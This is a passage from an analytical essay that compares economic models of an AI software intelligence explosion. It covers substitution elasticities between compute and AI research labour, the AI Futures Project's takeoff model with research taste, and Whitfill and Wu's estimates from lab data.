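Only the first row gives an acceleration, so Forethought's median forecast of an explosion depends on this adjustment being small. However, its range for r_cog, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes almost all of these values.

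One reason Forethought gives for a small adjustment is that near-frontier experiments matter most, and their number did not grow with compute because the largest runs grew too. If that is right, n was close to zero, and researchers produced the last decade's progress with little or no growth in the number of these experiments. Sceptics' argument that compute will be a bottleneck also relies on the importance of near-frontier experiments, so they can't also claim that growth in such experiments explains past progress.

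### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

All the conditions so far treat the supply of experiments as fixed because the supply of chips is fixed. Forethought objects that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Eth and Davidson's example, if software improved until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

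The objection changes the conditions for an explosion. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software allows κ per cent more useful experiments. If κ is one, experiments and AI labour both grow in step with software. Doubling both inputs doubles research input at any σ, so the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 even if the two inputs are strong complements. If κ is lower and σ is below one, experiments grow more slowly than labour and eventually set the pace, and the condition becomes

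φ + κ·λ > 1

With κ = 0, this condition reduces to Whitfill and Wu's for σ < 1. With φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.6, it requires κ above 0.42, so every tenfold improvement in software must allow at least 2.6 times as many experiments (own arithmetic). This seems a modest requirement, and if it is met, even a very low σ does not prevent the explosion.

There is some reason to expect κ to be below one. A lab uses much of its experiment compute to train models, while its AI researchers need compute to run. Some software improvements, such as storing a finished model's numbers less precisely, help with running models more than with training them. Training efficiency and running efficiency could therefore grow at different rates, and whichever input grew more slowly would hold back research.

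A sceptic can reply that κ is zero for the experiments that matter, because better algorithms do not increase Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments. A lab with better software can repeat last year's experiments with less compute, but it may not learn from them how to improve this year's model.

Forethought answers that labs may not need near-frontier experiments, because they could learn to extrapolate from ever smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, this is a claim that the factor for extrapolating from smaller runs will rise. The factor has to rise because a constant one, whether 10 or 1,000, has no effect on the conditions for an explosion. To produce a κ of 0.42, it would have to rise about 300-fold while software improved a millionfold. A lab that can now learn what it needs from runs 1,000 times smaller than its largest would then have to learn it from runs about 300,000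 times smaller (own arithmetic).

Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is good evidence that extrapolation over three orders of magnitude can work, but weaker evidence that labs can keep extending the range. OpenAI was also predicting how a chosen design would behave as it grew, whereas a lab testing a new technique needs to know whether the technique still beats the old one at full size.

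A lab could avoid the problem by using better software to train models of the same capability with less and less compute, rather than to train more capable ones. The largest run would shrink while research compute stayed the same, so the lab could run more near-frontier experiments and κ would be one. At the end, the lab could use its efficient algorithms and its huge AI workforce to train a much more capable system.

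This seems possible for a while, but in the meantime the lab would have to give up smarter AI researchers and rely on more copies of the existing ones. It would also have to hope that algorithms developed on small runs still worked on large ones. If they didn't, the lab would hit the compute limit when it returned to large runs.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what to count as K than about σ. Whether Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is above or below 1 depends on whether K is raw compute or near-frontier experiments. Even if we knew σ for raw compute, we would also need to know κ to resolve much of the disagreement.

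### Does the CES function miss the feedback?

A broader objection is that the CES function is static, since it relates a lab's compute and labour in a given month to its research in that month. An explosion depends on whether the ideas a lab accumulates make the same chips and researchers more productive over time. Even if extra labour achieved little in any one month, better software might keep raising the productivity of both inputs.

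We can write this down as a constant-compute model. Let a be the exponent on compute in the production of ideas and b the exponent on cognitive labour. Let κ again be the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the effective supply of experiments, and let η be the percentage by which it raises effective AI labour. With hardware fixed, everything that doesn't depend on software collapses into a constant c:

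dS/dt = c·S^(φ + a·κ + b·η)

Progress explodes if the exponent is above one. η is probably the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has yet observed how much a better AI system adds to research that AI systems do by themselves. The history of other technologies is little help, because in most fields a discovery doesn't make the researchers more able.

A CES function alone can't predict an explosion, so the objection is correct on that point. But the two kinds of equation can be combined. Whitfill and Wu put a CES function inside an idea-production law, which supplies the feedback. The constant-compute model also assumes a value of σ, because multiplying powers of compute and labour together is the same as setting σ to one.

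For example, with φ = 0.75, a = b = 0.3, η = 1 and κ = 0, the exponent is 1.05 and progress explodes. If the same two inputs had a σ below one, labour's contribution would fade as labour became abundant, the exponent would drop towards 0.75, and there would be no explosion (own arithmetic). The two versions have the same feedback and differ only in the static part, which the objection leaves out.

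Forecasters who model only part of an explosion have a more practical defence of σ = 1. If AI automates most but not all research, and compute keeps growing meanwhile, the ratio of effective labour to compute may change by only a factor of 10 to 100. The defence works well for a tenfold change, because ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give nearly the same research speed. But a hundredfold change makes research 6 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 10 times as fast with ρ = 0 (own arithmetic with α = 0.5 and λ = 1). The defence fails for models in which AI fully automates coding or research while the number of chips stays fixed, because labour can then grow without limit relative to compute.

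Cunningham and colleagues draw the economy of AI research as a graph, so they don't have to choose σ. Each arrow is an effect, such as that of AI capability on research, and has an elasticity. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. This method treats compute and labour the same way. In the example above, a loop runs from software through AI labour to research and back, with a strength of λ·s, or 0.3 at the start. If software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, a second loop runs through the supply of experiments. With a κ of 0.5, its strength is 0.15. Progress accelerates if the sum of the two strengths exceeds 1 − φ, which is 0.25 (own arithmetic).

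With σ below one, the loop through labour weakens as AI researchers multiply, while the loop through experiments strengthens because experiments become the scarce input. In this example, the strength of the experiment loop would end up at κ·λ, or 0.3, and progress would keep accelerating. If better software didn't reduce the compute each experiment needs, both loops would end at zero.

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they appear to be getting stronger. The group also separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, because an AI system might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at other economically valuable work. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two members of the group say they want to know whether to expect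 AI capabilities to accelerate. The current strength of the loops is not enough to answer that, because it could change. Labs are still adding chips, so a loop that runs through AI labour could grow stronger every year as AI takes over more research, and then weaken once labour had outgrown the supply of experiments.

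## The AI Futures Model: two elasticities and a ceiling set by judgement

In the model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, AI takes over coding one task at a time and experiment compute is a separate input, so the model has two substitution parameters, one between coding tasks and one between coding labour and compute. The model multiplies the result by research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. As the AI Futures Project describes it, AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without people.

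Most of the parameter values below come from Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who talked to two of the developers for about an hour. He summarised the equations in a post under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One developer replied that Kwa had left out the limits on research taste, but did not dispute any of his numbers.

### From coding tasks to coding labour

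In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Once AI can do a task, it also becomes more efficient at it. The lab splits its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders, and assigns its human and AI coders to tasks as productively as it can.

A CES function with a ρ_task of −2 then combines the work on all the tasks. This means an elasticity of one-third, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy and half of Davidson's 0.67 for research tasks. If AI does an unlimited amount of work on half of the coding tasks, total coding labour can rise at most 2.8-fold. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 32-fold (own arithmetic).

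Kwa's later, simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), allows no substitution between tasks, so the limits fall to 2 and 10 (own arithmetic). The two models differ more at the end of automation. The AI Futures Project's curve levels off at 105 per cent by default, so it passes 100 per cent at a finite level of effective compute, and from then on the lab needs no human coders. Kwa finds the 105 figure somewhat arbitrary. In his own model, automation approaches 100 per cent without reaching it, and people always remain a bottleneck.

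The AI Futures Project's model next penalises parallel work by raising coding labour to the power λ, which is about 0.5, so having 100 times as many coders increases effective coding labour only about tenfold. The model applies this penalty to coding labour alone, before combining it with compute, whereas the idea-production law applies λ to the whole research input.

### Experiment throughput

The second CES function combines coding labour L with experiment compute K to give experiment throughput X, the rate at which a lab gets through experiments:

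X = [α·(K^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ζ describes diminishing returns to compute. Its default is 0.65, so a tenfold increase in chips counts as about a 4.5-fold increase (own calculation). Kwa gives the median ρ as −0.155.

The two exponents make this ρ hard to compare with the values in other models. A ρ of −0.155 implies an elasticity of 0.87, but that is the elasticity between the two inputs after the model has applied its penalties. The elasticity between actual chips and actual coders is about 0.92, and varies only between 0.91 and 0.93 with the mix of inputs (own arithmetic).

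The developers draw their parameters from ranges, so ρ differs between simulations, but it stays constant within each one. The same formulas apply from the first stage to the last. Lifland points out that labs might move towards research that needs less compute, but he accounts for this only by adjusting the model's forecast by hand.

### Working back from the ceiling

The developers estimate how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, and how much it would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. They then look for values of ρ and the other CES parameters that fit these estimates.

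Suppose M is the research pace with unlimited coding labour, as a multiple of today's, and D is the factor by which research slows down after the cut in compute. If we measure both inputs relative to today, the function gives

M = α^(1/ρ)

D = [α·10^(−ζρ) + 1 − α]^(−1/ρ)

The first equation is the speed ceiling, and it can be rewritten as α = M^ρ. But there are three unknowns (α, ρ and ζ), so two estimates aren't enough. The missing information could come from the opposite extreme, where compute is unlimited and the coders stay as they are. If N is the pace in that case, then N = (1 − α)^(1/ρ), and combining this with the first equation gives

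M^ρ + N^ρ = 1

The two extremes together therefore determine ρ, and the slowdown D then determines ζ.

The 90 per cent interval for M runs from 2.0 to 201, with a midpoint of 20 on a logarithmic scale. With a ρ of −0.155, that midpoint implies a compute weight of 0.63, a slowdown by a factor of 2.7 when compute is cut to a tenth, and an N of about 600 (own arithmetic). The examples that follow use these values, which are consistent with one another but are not the developers' medians.

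The table shows what happens to ρ if we change the ceiling and keep one of the other judgements fixed. (All figures are own arithmetic.)

| Ceiling with unlimited coding labour (M) | ρ, if a tenth of the compute slows research 2.7-fold and ζ = 0.65 | ρ, if unlimited compute speeds research up 600-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.27 |
| 20 | −0.155 | −0.155 |
| 201 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

At the low end of the interval, the answer depends heavily on which other judgement we trust. A ceiling of 2 combined with a 2.7-fold slowdown would mean unlimited chips could make research only 1.7 times as fast with today's coders, which is hard to believe. Anyone who takes the sceptical view of labour should probably also expect a larger slowdown from losing compute.

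The weight α matters as much here as in the simpler examples. With the usual α of 0.5, a ρ of −0.155 would give a ceiling of 87 instead of 20 (own arithmetic). The AI Futures Project's median ρ falls within the range Forethought considers most likely, but the two may still expect quite different ceilings.

### What the judgements rest on

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The developers polled AI researchers on how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute. Researchers have at least some experience of getting more or less compute than they wanted, but nobody has worked in a lab with unlimited coders, so it is unsurprising that the interval for the ceiling spans a factor of 100.

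One way to form an opinion about the ceiling is to imagine a lab worse than today's. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary companies that have the same total compute but different numbers of researchers and different amounts of time. It argues that if you think a lab with far fewer researchers and much less time would make much less progress, you should expect a lab with many fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more.

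The thought experiment works better for small changes than for large ones. In the example with a ceiling of 20, cutting coding labour to a tenth (after the parallel penalty) divides throughput by 2.6, and raising it tenfold multiplies throughput by 2.1. With a thousandfold change, the cut divides throughput by 32, but the increase multiplies it by only 6 (own arithmetic). A shortage of coders can therefore slow a lab severely even if a huge surplus would help it little, as would happen under a compute bottleneck. The thought experiment gives good reason to doubt a ceiling as low as 2, but it can't be used to determine whether the ceiling is 20 or 200.

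Kwa asked Lifland why the model doesn't use a Cobb-Douglas function, given that the plausible range for ρ includes zero. According to Kwa's note for METR, Lifland answered that Cobb-Douglas would implausibly give infinite progress if compute became infinite while labour stayed constant. So at least part of the case for a negative ρ comes from the extreme of unlimited compute, even though a software explosion would involve abundant labour and limited compute.

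Kwa was less sure that infinite progress is implausible. He thinks a lab with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times, and that the resulting system might then develop in months algorithms that would take humans billions of years. His first guess fits the CES function well, since an N of 600 lies within that range. The second doesn't, but it is about a lab that already has superintelligent researchers, so it is little evidence of what today's coders could do with unlimited chips.

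In a July analysis of how much AI helps researchers, METR (2026) calls Cobb-Douglas similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes for labour and compute. The two are similar for small changes in labour, but a thousandfold rise in coding labour, measured after the penalty, would raise throughput 13-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 6-fold in the example (own arithmetic).

### Research taste multiplies the result

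The ceiling on throughput doesn't by itself cap the pace of research, because the model multiplies throughput by research taste, T. The idea-production law then becomes

dS/dt = S^(1−β)·T·X

where β says how quickly software improvements get harder to find. (In the notation used so far, φ = 1 − β.) Better software raises effective training compute, which makes the AI systems better at coding and gives them better taste.

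The developers assume human taste is lognormally distributed, with a researcher at the 99.9th percentile getting 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI taste starts at some level when coding becomes fully automated and then rises as a power of effective compute. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it has surpassed, and the lab's taste is the average over everyone who remains. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once the whole lab relies on AI's judgement.

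If throughput has reached its ceiling of 20 and taste then improves fiftyfold, research goes 1,000 times as fast as it did at the start, although the lab runs no more experiments than it did before taste improved. Without the better taste, the lab would have needed about 410 times as many chips to reach the same speed (own arithmetic).

Better taste has a different effect from a rising elasticity. It makes every experiment more valuable, so it speeds up research even if a lab's coders and chips stay the same, and it doesn't change the value of a coder relative to a chip. A higher elasticity (a higher ρ) makes extra coders more useful when compute is scarce. If today's mix of coders and chips is the baseline, it has no effect until that mix changes.

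Still, multiplying taste by throughput assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between them, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, so good enough taste can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Nobody estimated this third elasticity, and it is more favourable to a fast takeoff than the two that have explicit values. A separate limit on how good taste can become prevents infinite progress.

### When taste alone is enough

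*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines a "taste-only singularity" as AI progress that keeps accelerating because of better taste, without more compute or better coding. Suppose taste rises by m per cent when software, S, improves by 1 per cent. With throughput fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β.

Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. The developers' median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. Progress therefore slows in the median case, though 38 per cent of the simulations have a taste-only singularity. Measured in doublings of software instead of taste, the median slowdown is about 5 per cent per doubling (own arithmetic). In Forethought's simulation, each doubling took about 3 per cent less time than the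 last. The two models have very different structures, but the median in both is close to the border between acceleration and slowdown.

The substitution parameter ρ does not appear in this condition. A severe compute bottleneck slows research, but it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates or slows down once taste is the only thing improving. By contrast, Whitfill and Wu find that when σ is below one, an explosion requires φ to be above one. In the AI Futures Project's median case φ is only 0.685, yet a somewhat higher m would be enough for an explosion. The results differ because compute eventually limits what smarter AI can contribute if it enters the equations as more labour, but not if it enters as better taste.

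AI Futures Project expects taste to be the main driver of any software explosion, and argues that estimating taste directly is more useful than converting everything into numbers of researchers, as Forethought does. Choosing better experiments does seem different from running more of them, but it is much less clear that taste can keep improving without a matching increase in experiments. One reader objected in the forum discussion that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out. Old lessons also become less reliable as the field moves on to larger models and new methods, so a lab has to keep running experiments just to maintain its judgement. AI might absorb everything in the textbooks at once, but that would be a one-time gain. If this objection is right, part of T belongs inside the compute bottleneck, and m should fall as labour outgrows the supply of experiments.

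The evidence on very high levels of taste is also thin. In a survey of 12 people, the developers found that an additional standard deviation of ability was worth about as much near the top of the human range as it was on average across the upper half. This supports their exponential formula among humans, though they warn against relying heavily on so few answers. Kwa pointed out that, under the same formula, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and said he had no idea whether this is true. A developer replied that the limits on taste make its growth slower than exponential in practice and that the formula is a good approximation around the human range. However, an explosion would depend on what happens well beyond that range.

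### If superhuman researchers need less compute

Kwa also questioned whether the CES function still holds when labour and compute take extreme values. The estimates behind it are for human researchers who suddenly get ten times the compute or unlimited help with coding. Superhuman researchers might learn to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate so well that the penalty for parallel work shrinks. He wasn't sure whether these changes would differ from giving the researchers better research taste.

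The developer who replied agreed that the model should ideally have different parallel penalties for AI and human labour. The reply didn't address the compute needed per experiment, which is the more important half of the objection. The table below compares the possible changes, using the example with a ceiling of 20. (All figures are own arithmetic and show the pace of research as a multiple of today's.)

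| Change in the lab | Today's coders | 10,000 times as many coders | Unlimited coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.9 | 20 |
| Smaller parallel penalty (λ = 0.7) | 1 | 5.6 | 20 |
| ρ rises to zero | 1 | 5.5 | no ceiling |
| Research taste doubles | 2 | 7.8 | 40 |
| Each experiment needs a tenth of the compute | 2.5 | 12 | 89 |

Cutting the compute per experiment raises the ceiling, whereas better coordination only gets a lab there sooner. With unlimited coders, a tenfold cut has exactly the same effect as a 4.5-fold improvement in taste. With fewer coders, the cut helps less, because the lab also needs people or AI systems to write the code for the additional experiments. So Kwa's suspicion is correct near the ceiling, but a modeller who represented using less compute per experiment as better taste would exaggerate the gain early on.

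The model also doesn't let more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. It counts experiment compute as physical compute and applies software efficiency only to training compute. In terms of the software-only models, κ is zero, so a lab that makes its algorithms a thousand times more efficient can't run any more experiments on the same chips. That is reasonable if only near-frontier experiments matter. If smaller experiments are also informative, the model overstates the compute bottleneck, although its estimates of taste may already include some of the missing benefit.

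### The 2026 updates

The main revisions in 2026 concern the start of takeoff. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The original model estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In August, AI Futures Project added evidence from AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work, which moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

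These revisions don't directly concern how well coders can substitute for chips, but automating coding earlier can still change the takeoff that follows. The model assumes that compute grows more slowly in later years, so a lab that automates coding sooner gets new chips faster during its takeoff. This eases the bottleneck without any change in ρ.

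## What has been measured in AI research

Modellers have had to guess the substitution parameter ρ because almost nobody has measured how well labour can replace compute in an AI lab. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, in two ways. The first estimate was far above 1 and the second was close to 0.

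### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff that gets a given amount of research done. Compute per employee should then respond to relative prices:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

Here w is average pay, r is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the slope of the line. Each company has its own constant, which allows for lasting differences in productivity. L counts only people, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. They have 27 annual observations, although the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

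The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. These get more expensive as training runs grow, so the equation gains a term for training compute:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln(K_train)

The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

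An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers (own arithmetic). Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab's compute per employee rises sixfold, and its largest training run grows tenfold. If the input is raw compute, its quantity rises sixfold when its price halves, so σ is 2.6. If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one now needs ten times the compute, so its price relative to wages rises fivefold and the lab runs 40% fewer per employee. That is a small cut for such a large price rise, so σ is only 0.3.

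In both versions, the lab's spending on compute triples relative to its spending on wages. Firms spend relatively more on an input that gets cheaper if it is a substitute for labour, and on one that gets more expensive if it is a complement. Compute has become cheaper and experiments have become more expensive, so the same rise in spending suggests substitutes if the input is compute and complements if it is experiments.

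Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with other samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Only the part of pay differences that local wages predict | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
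| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate for raw compute in the last row falls below one. That calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, so the price of a useful unit of compute falls much faster than the price of a chip.

The adjustment looks incomplete. Better algorithms lower the price of useful compute and give the lab more of it, but Whitfill and Wu appear to have adjusted only the price. If we adjust both price and quantity and treat all the variables as smooth trends, σ is about 1.5 (own arithmetic). So the data still suggest that compute and labour are substitutes when K is raw compute, though less strongly than the main estimate does.

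### Weak points in the data

Standard errors calculated from four companies are unreliable. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, based on their own view of how far off each variable could be, and the standard errors rose to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. The 95 per cent intervals then run from about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and from about −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments (own arithmetic). The second interval includes most of the values economists have found in manufacturing.

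Research compute is the weakest variable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they added up published estimates of the compute used to train each company's notable models, repeating the previous year's figure if a company released nothing major. They then divided by three, because the news outlet The Information had reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year.

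The 1:3 ratio of research to training compute may be badly wrong even for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI traces it to two reported items, 3 billion dollars of "compute to train models" and 1 billion of "research compute amortization", and finds their meaning unclear. Epoch AI's own estimate, in which final training runs took only about 10 per cent of the total, implies a ratio of 9:1, which is 27 times higher. The estimated quantities also look too low. The method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly 30 million dollars, whereas the reported figure is 1 billion.

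An error of the same proportion in every year does no harm, because it disappears into the constant. An error that changes over time can do a lot of harm. In the invented example above, the lab's research compute grew in step with its training runs. The table shows what happens to σ if the ratio between them changed during the same period. (All figures are own arithmetic.)

| Change in the ratio of research to training compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
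|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Unchanged | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Doubled | 3.6 | −0.1 |

A fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, apart from any constant factor for extrapolating from smaller runs. One of the second estimate's two inputs therefore doesn't vary, so the estimate depends entirely on how the companies' headcounts grew. Whitfill and Wu admit that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

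They suggest a test for choosing between the versions. If the raw-compute version is right, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ. In their data, σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10. But their figure for research compute is a third of their figure for training compute, so any error in the training figure appears on both sides of the equation. This could change σ even if the raw-compute version were correct. It also helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely (R² = 0.98).

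The headcount and pay data have problems too. The headcounts include product and operations staff, whose numbers probably grew faster than those of researchers after ChatGPT's release. Whitfill and Wu pieced together much of the pay data from job adverts and salary websites, assuming that salary always makes up 40 per cent of total pay. If the value of employees' shares grew faster than their salaries, researchers became more expensive than the data show, and the true σ for raw compute is lower than estimated.

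The assumption that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour is also doubtful for AI labs. Labs got much of their compute through partnerships with cloud companies, and may have bought some of it to serve future customers. They cannot hire and train thousands of researchers at once, whatever salaries they offer.

### Short run or long run?

Whitfill and Wu use annual data, but their estimate is closer to a long-run elasticity than to a short-run one. They compare levels rather than year-to-year changes, and over the decade they cover, compute steadily became cheaper and labs used more of it per employee. The slope therefore mostly reflects the difference between how labs worked in the mid-2010s and how they worked in 2024, after they had reorganised around large models.

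The estimate of σ may also be too high because it counts a change in the usefulness of compute as substitution. When researchers learned that larger models reliably perform better, compute became more useful, and labs would have bought more of it even if its price had not fallen. A regression on two trends treats this extra demand as a response to prices. Economists studying the whole economy face the same problem, but they have data from many more years and industries.

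To isolate short-run substitution, Whitfill and Wu would have to look at how labs respond within a year to a sudden change in the price of compute. Including the previous year's headcount would help show how slowly labs adjust. With 27 observations, though, errors that barely affect a ten-year trend could easily be larger than the year-to-year changes.

The estimates don't show substitution becoming easier over time. From 2020 onwards, σ for raw compute is 1.49, below the 2.58 for the whole period, but a standard error of 0.67 makes the difference hard to interpret. A falling σ would matter as much for takeoff as a rising one, because software progress could accelerate until σ dropped below one and then fizzle out.

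Like the historical record of economic growth, the data also come from a period when equipment per worker was rising. In a software explosion, compute per researcher would instead collapse.

### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

One argument against low substitution relies on the field's history rather than a regression. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude. Research labour grew by three or four, and perhaps by only two after adjusting for quality and the penalty on parallel work. If the two inputs were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them a hard bottleneck.

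Suppose that ρ is −0.4, that compute and labour matter equally today, and that compute per unit of labour was 10,000 times lower in 2012. Then 1 per cent more compute in 2012 would have raised the pace of research by 0.975 per cent, and 1 per cent more labour by only 0.025 per cent (own arithmetic). It is hard to believe that extra researchers would have added so little at a time when good ideas about network design made a visible difference and companies competed to hire the people who had them.

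One reply is that compute also became far cheaper relative to researchers, so labs should have bought much more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. We therefore can't infer anything about σ from the change in compute per researcher without comparing it with the change in relative prices.

This is correct, but the comparison doesn't justify a low σ. If compute became a thousand times cheaper relative to wages, a σ of 0.7 would imply that compute per researcher rose about 130-fold and that spending on compute fell to an eighth of its former level relative to spending on wages. If compute per researcher instead rose 10,000-fold, σ would be about 1.3 (own arithmetic). Labs have also been spending a growing share of their budgets on compute, whereas strong complementarity with raw compute predicts a shrinking share.

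Headcounts miss gains in researchers' productivity, for example from better programming tools. A defender of low σ could argue that such gains let effective labour keep up with compute, but the gains would have had to be several orders of magnitude.

A better defence is to count near-frontier experiments, whose number has probably stayed flat or fallen slightly. Over the last decade, labour may have grown a hundredfold, and effective labour tenfold after the usual penalties. If the two inputs mattered equally at the start and ρ is −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour would raise the weight on experiments from 50 to 72 per cent (own arithmetic). Compute would then be a worse bottleneck than before, but more researchers would still help, which fits what labs report. Growing compute budgets fit too, since a lab has to keep spending more to run the same number of these experiments.

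The history therefore counts heavily against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, but it provides little evidence about complementarity between labour and near-frontier experiments. This matches the split in Whitfill and Wu's results but doesn't independently confirm it, because both draw on the same decade of rapid growth in compute.

### Working back from a ceiling

Forethought gets its preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, by asking how fast trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve software on today's chips. Forethought thinks manufacturing data exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research, because these researchers would have far fewer opportunities in a washing-machine factory than in an AI lab.

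The ρ implied by a given ceiling depends on the compute weight, α. A ceiling of 10 implies a ρ of −0.52 if α is 0.3, −0.30 if α is 0.5, and −0.18 if α is two-thirds (own arithmetic). Two people who agree about the ceiling could therefore disagree about whether ρ lies inside Forethought's range.

The thought experiment also mixes the effects of substitution and talent. Suppose the ceiling is 30, but a factor of five comes from better ideas that would have helped just as much with plentiful compute. Substitution then accounts for only a sixfold rise, which implies a ρ of about −0.39 instead of −0.2 (own arithmetic). This distinction matters when comparing Forethought's range with estimates from factories, which leave talent out. It may not matter for a forecast that uses superintelligent labour as an input to the CES function, because the function then has to cover both effects.

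The ceiling is also a long-run quantity, because it assumes that superintelligent researchers have already redesigned the whole research process. A judgement about the ceiling is therefore evidence only about the value of ρ after the redesign. Someone could consistently believe that ρ would be −0.4 in the week the researchers arrived and −0.1 once they had finished.

Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. With α = 0.5, someone who believes that unlimited talent could speed up software progress only fivefold should hold a ρ of about −0.43 (own arithmetic), close to the value that Forethought set out to dispute. Experiments take time, which is one reason to believe in the low ceiling. If a quarter of a typical project's duration is spent waiting for runs that nobody can shorten, faster thinking can speed up the project at most fourfold. The lab could run more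 projects at once, but on a fixed stock of chips each would get less compute and take longer. Forethought's researchers would try to escape this limit with smaller experiments, so the disagreement is again about how much a lab can learn from those.

### Why today's speed-up reveals little

AI systems already do much of the coding in AI labs, but it is hard to infer an elasticity from the resulting speed-up. METR's interactive calculator, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, shows this difficulty. Its σ describes substitution between coding and a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing, and does not involve compute.

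The calculator starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa sets out the equations in METR's July note. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and M the rise in code output. If researchers divide their time in the best way and AI helps with nothing else, the output of each researcher rises by a factor of

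U = [β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

and code output rises by

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We know that M is 8, and Kwa sets β to 0.5. Each value of σ then implies a different g, but almost the same U:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
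| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

For values of σ between 0.5 and 2, the estimated rise in researchers' output stays within about 3 per cent of 2.83-fold. A low σ implies that AI made coding extremely fast, because researchers would have moved most of their time to other work and still produced eight times as much code. With a high σ, part of the extra code comes from spending more hours on it. The two effects nearly cancel because the eightfold rise in code happens to be close to e², the value at which small changes in σ around one stop affecting researchers' output. If code output had risen 50-fold, the same equations would give a rise in researchers' output ranging from 3.7-fold at a σ of 0.5 to 13.5-fold at a σ of 2 (own arithmetic).

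Measuring the 2.8-fold gain directly would therefore provide almost no information about σ. How researchers spend their time is much more informative. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that researchers still spend more than 17 per cent of their time coding and that AI speeds up coding less than 23-fold, which means σ is at least 0.5.

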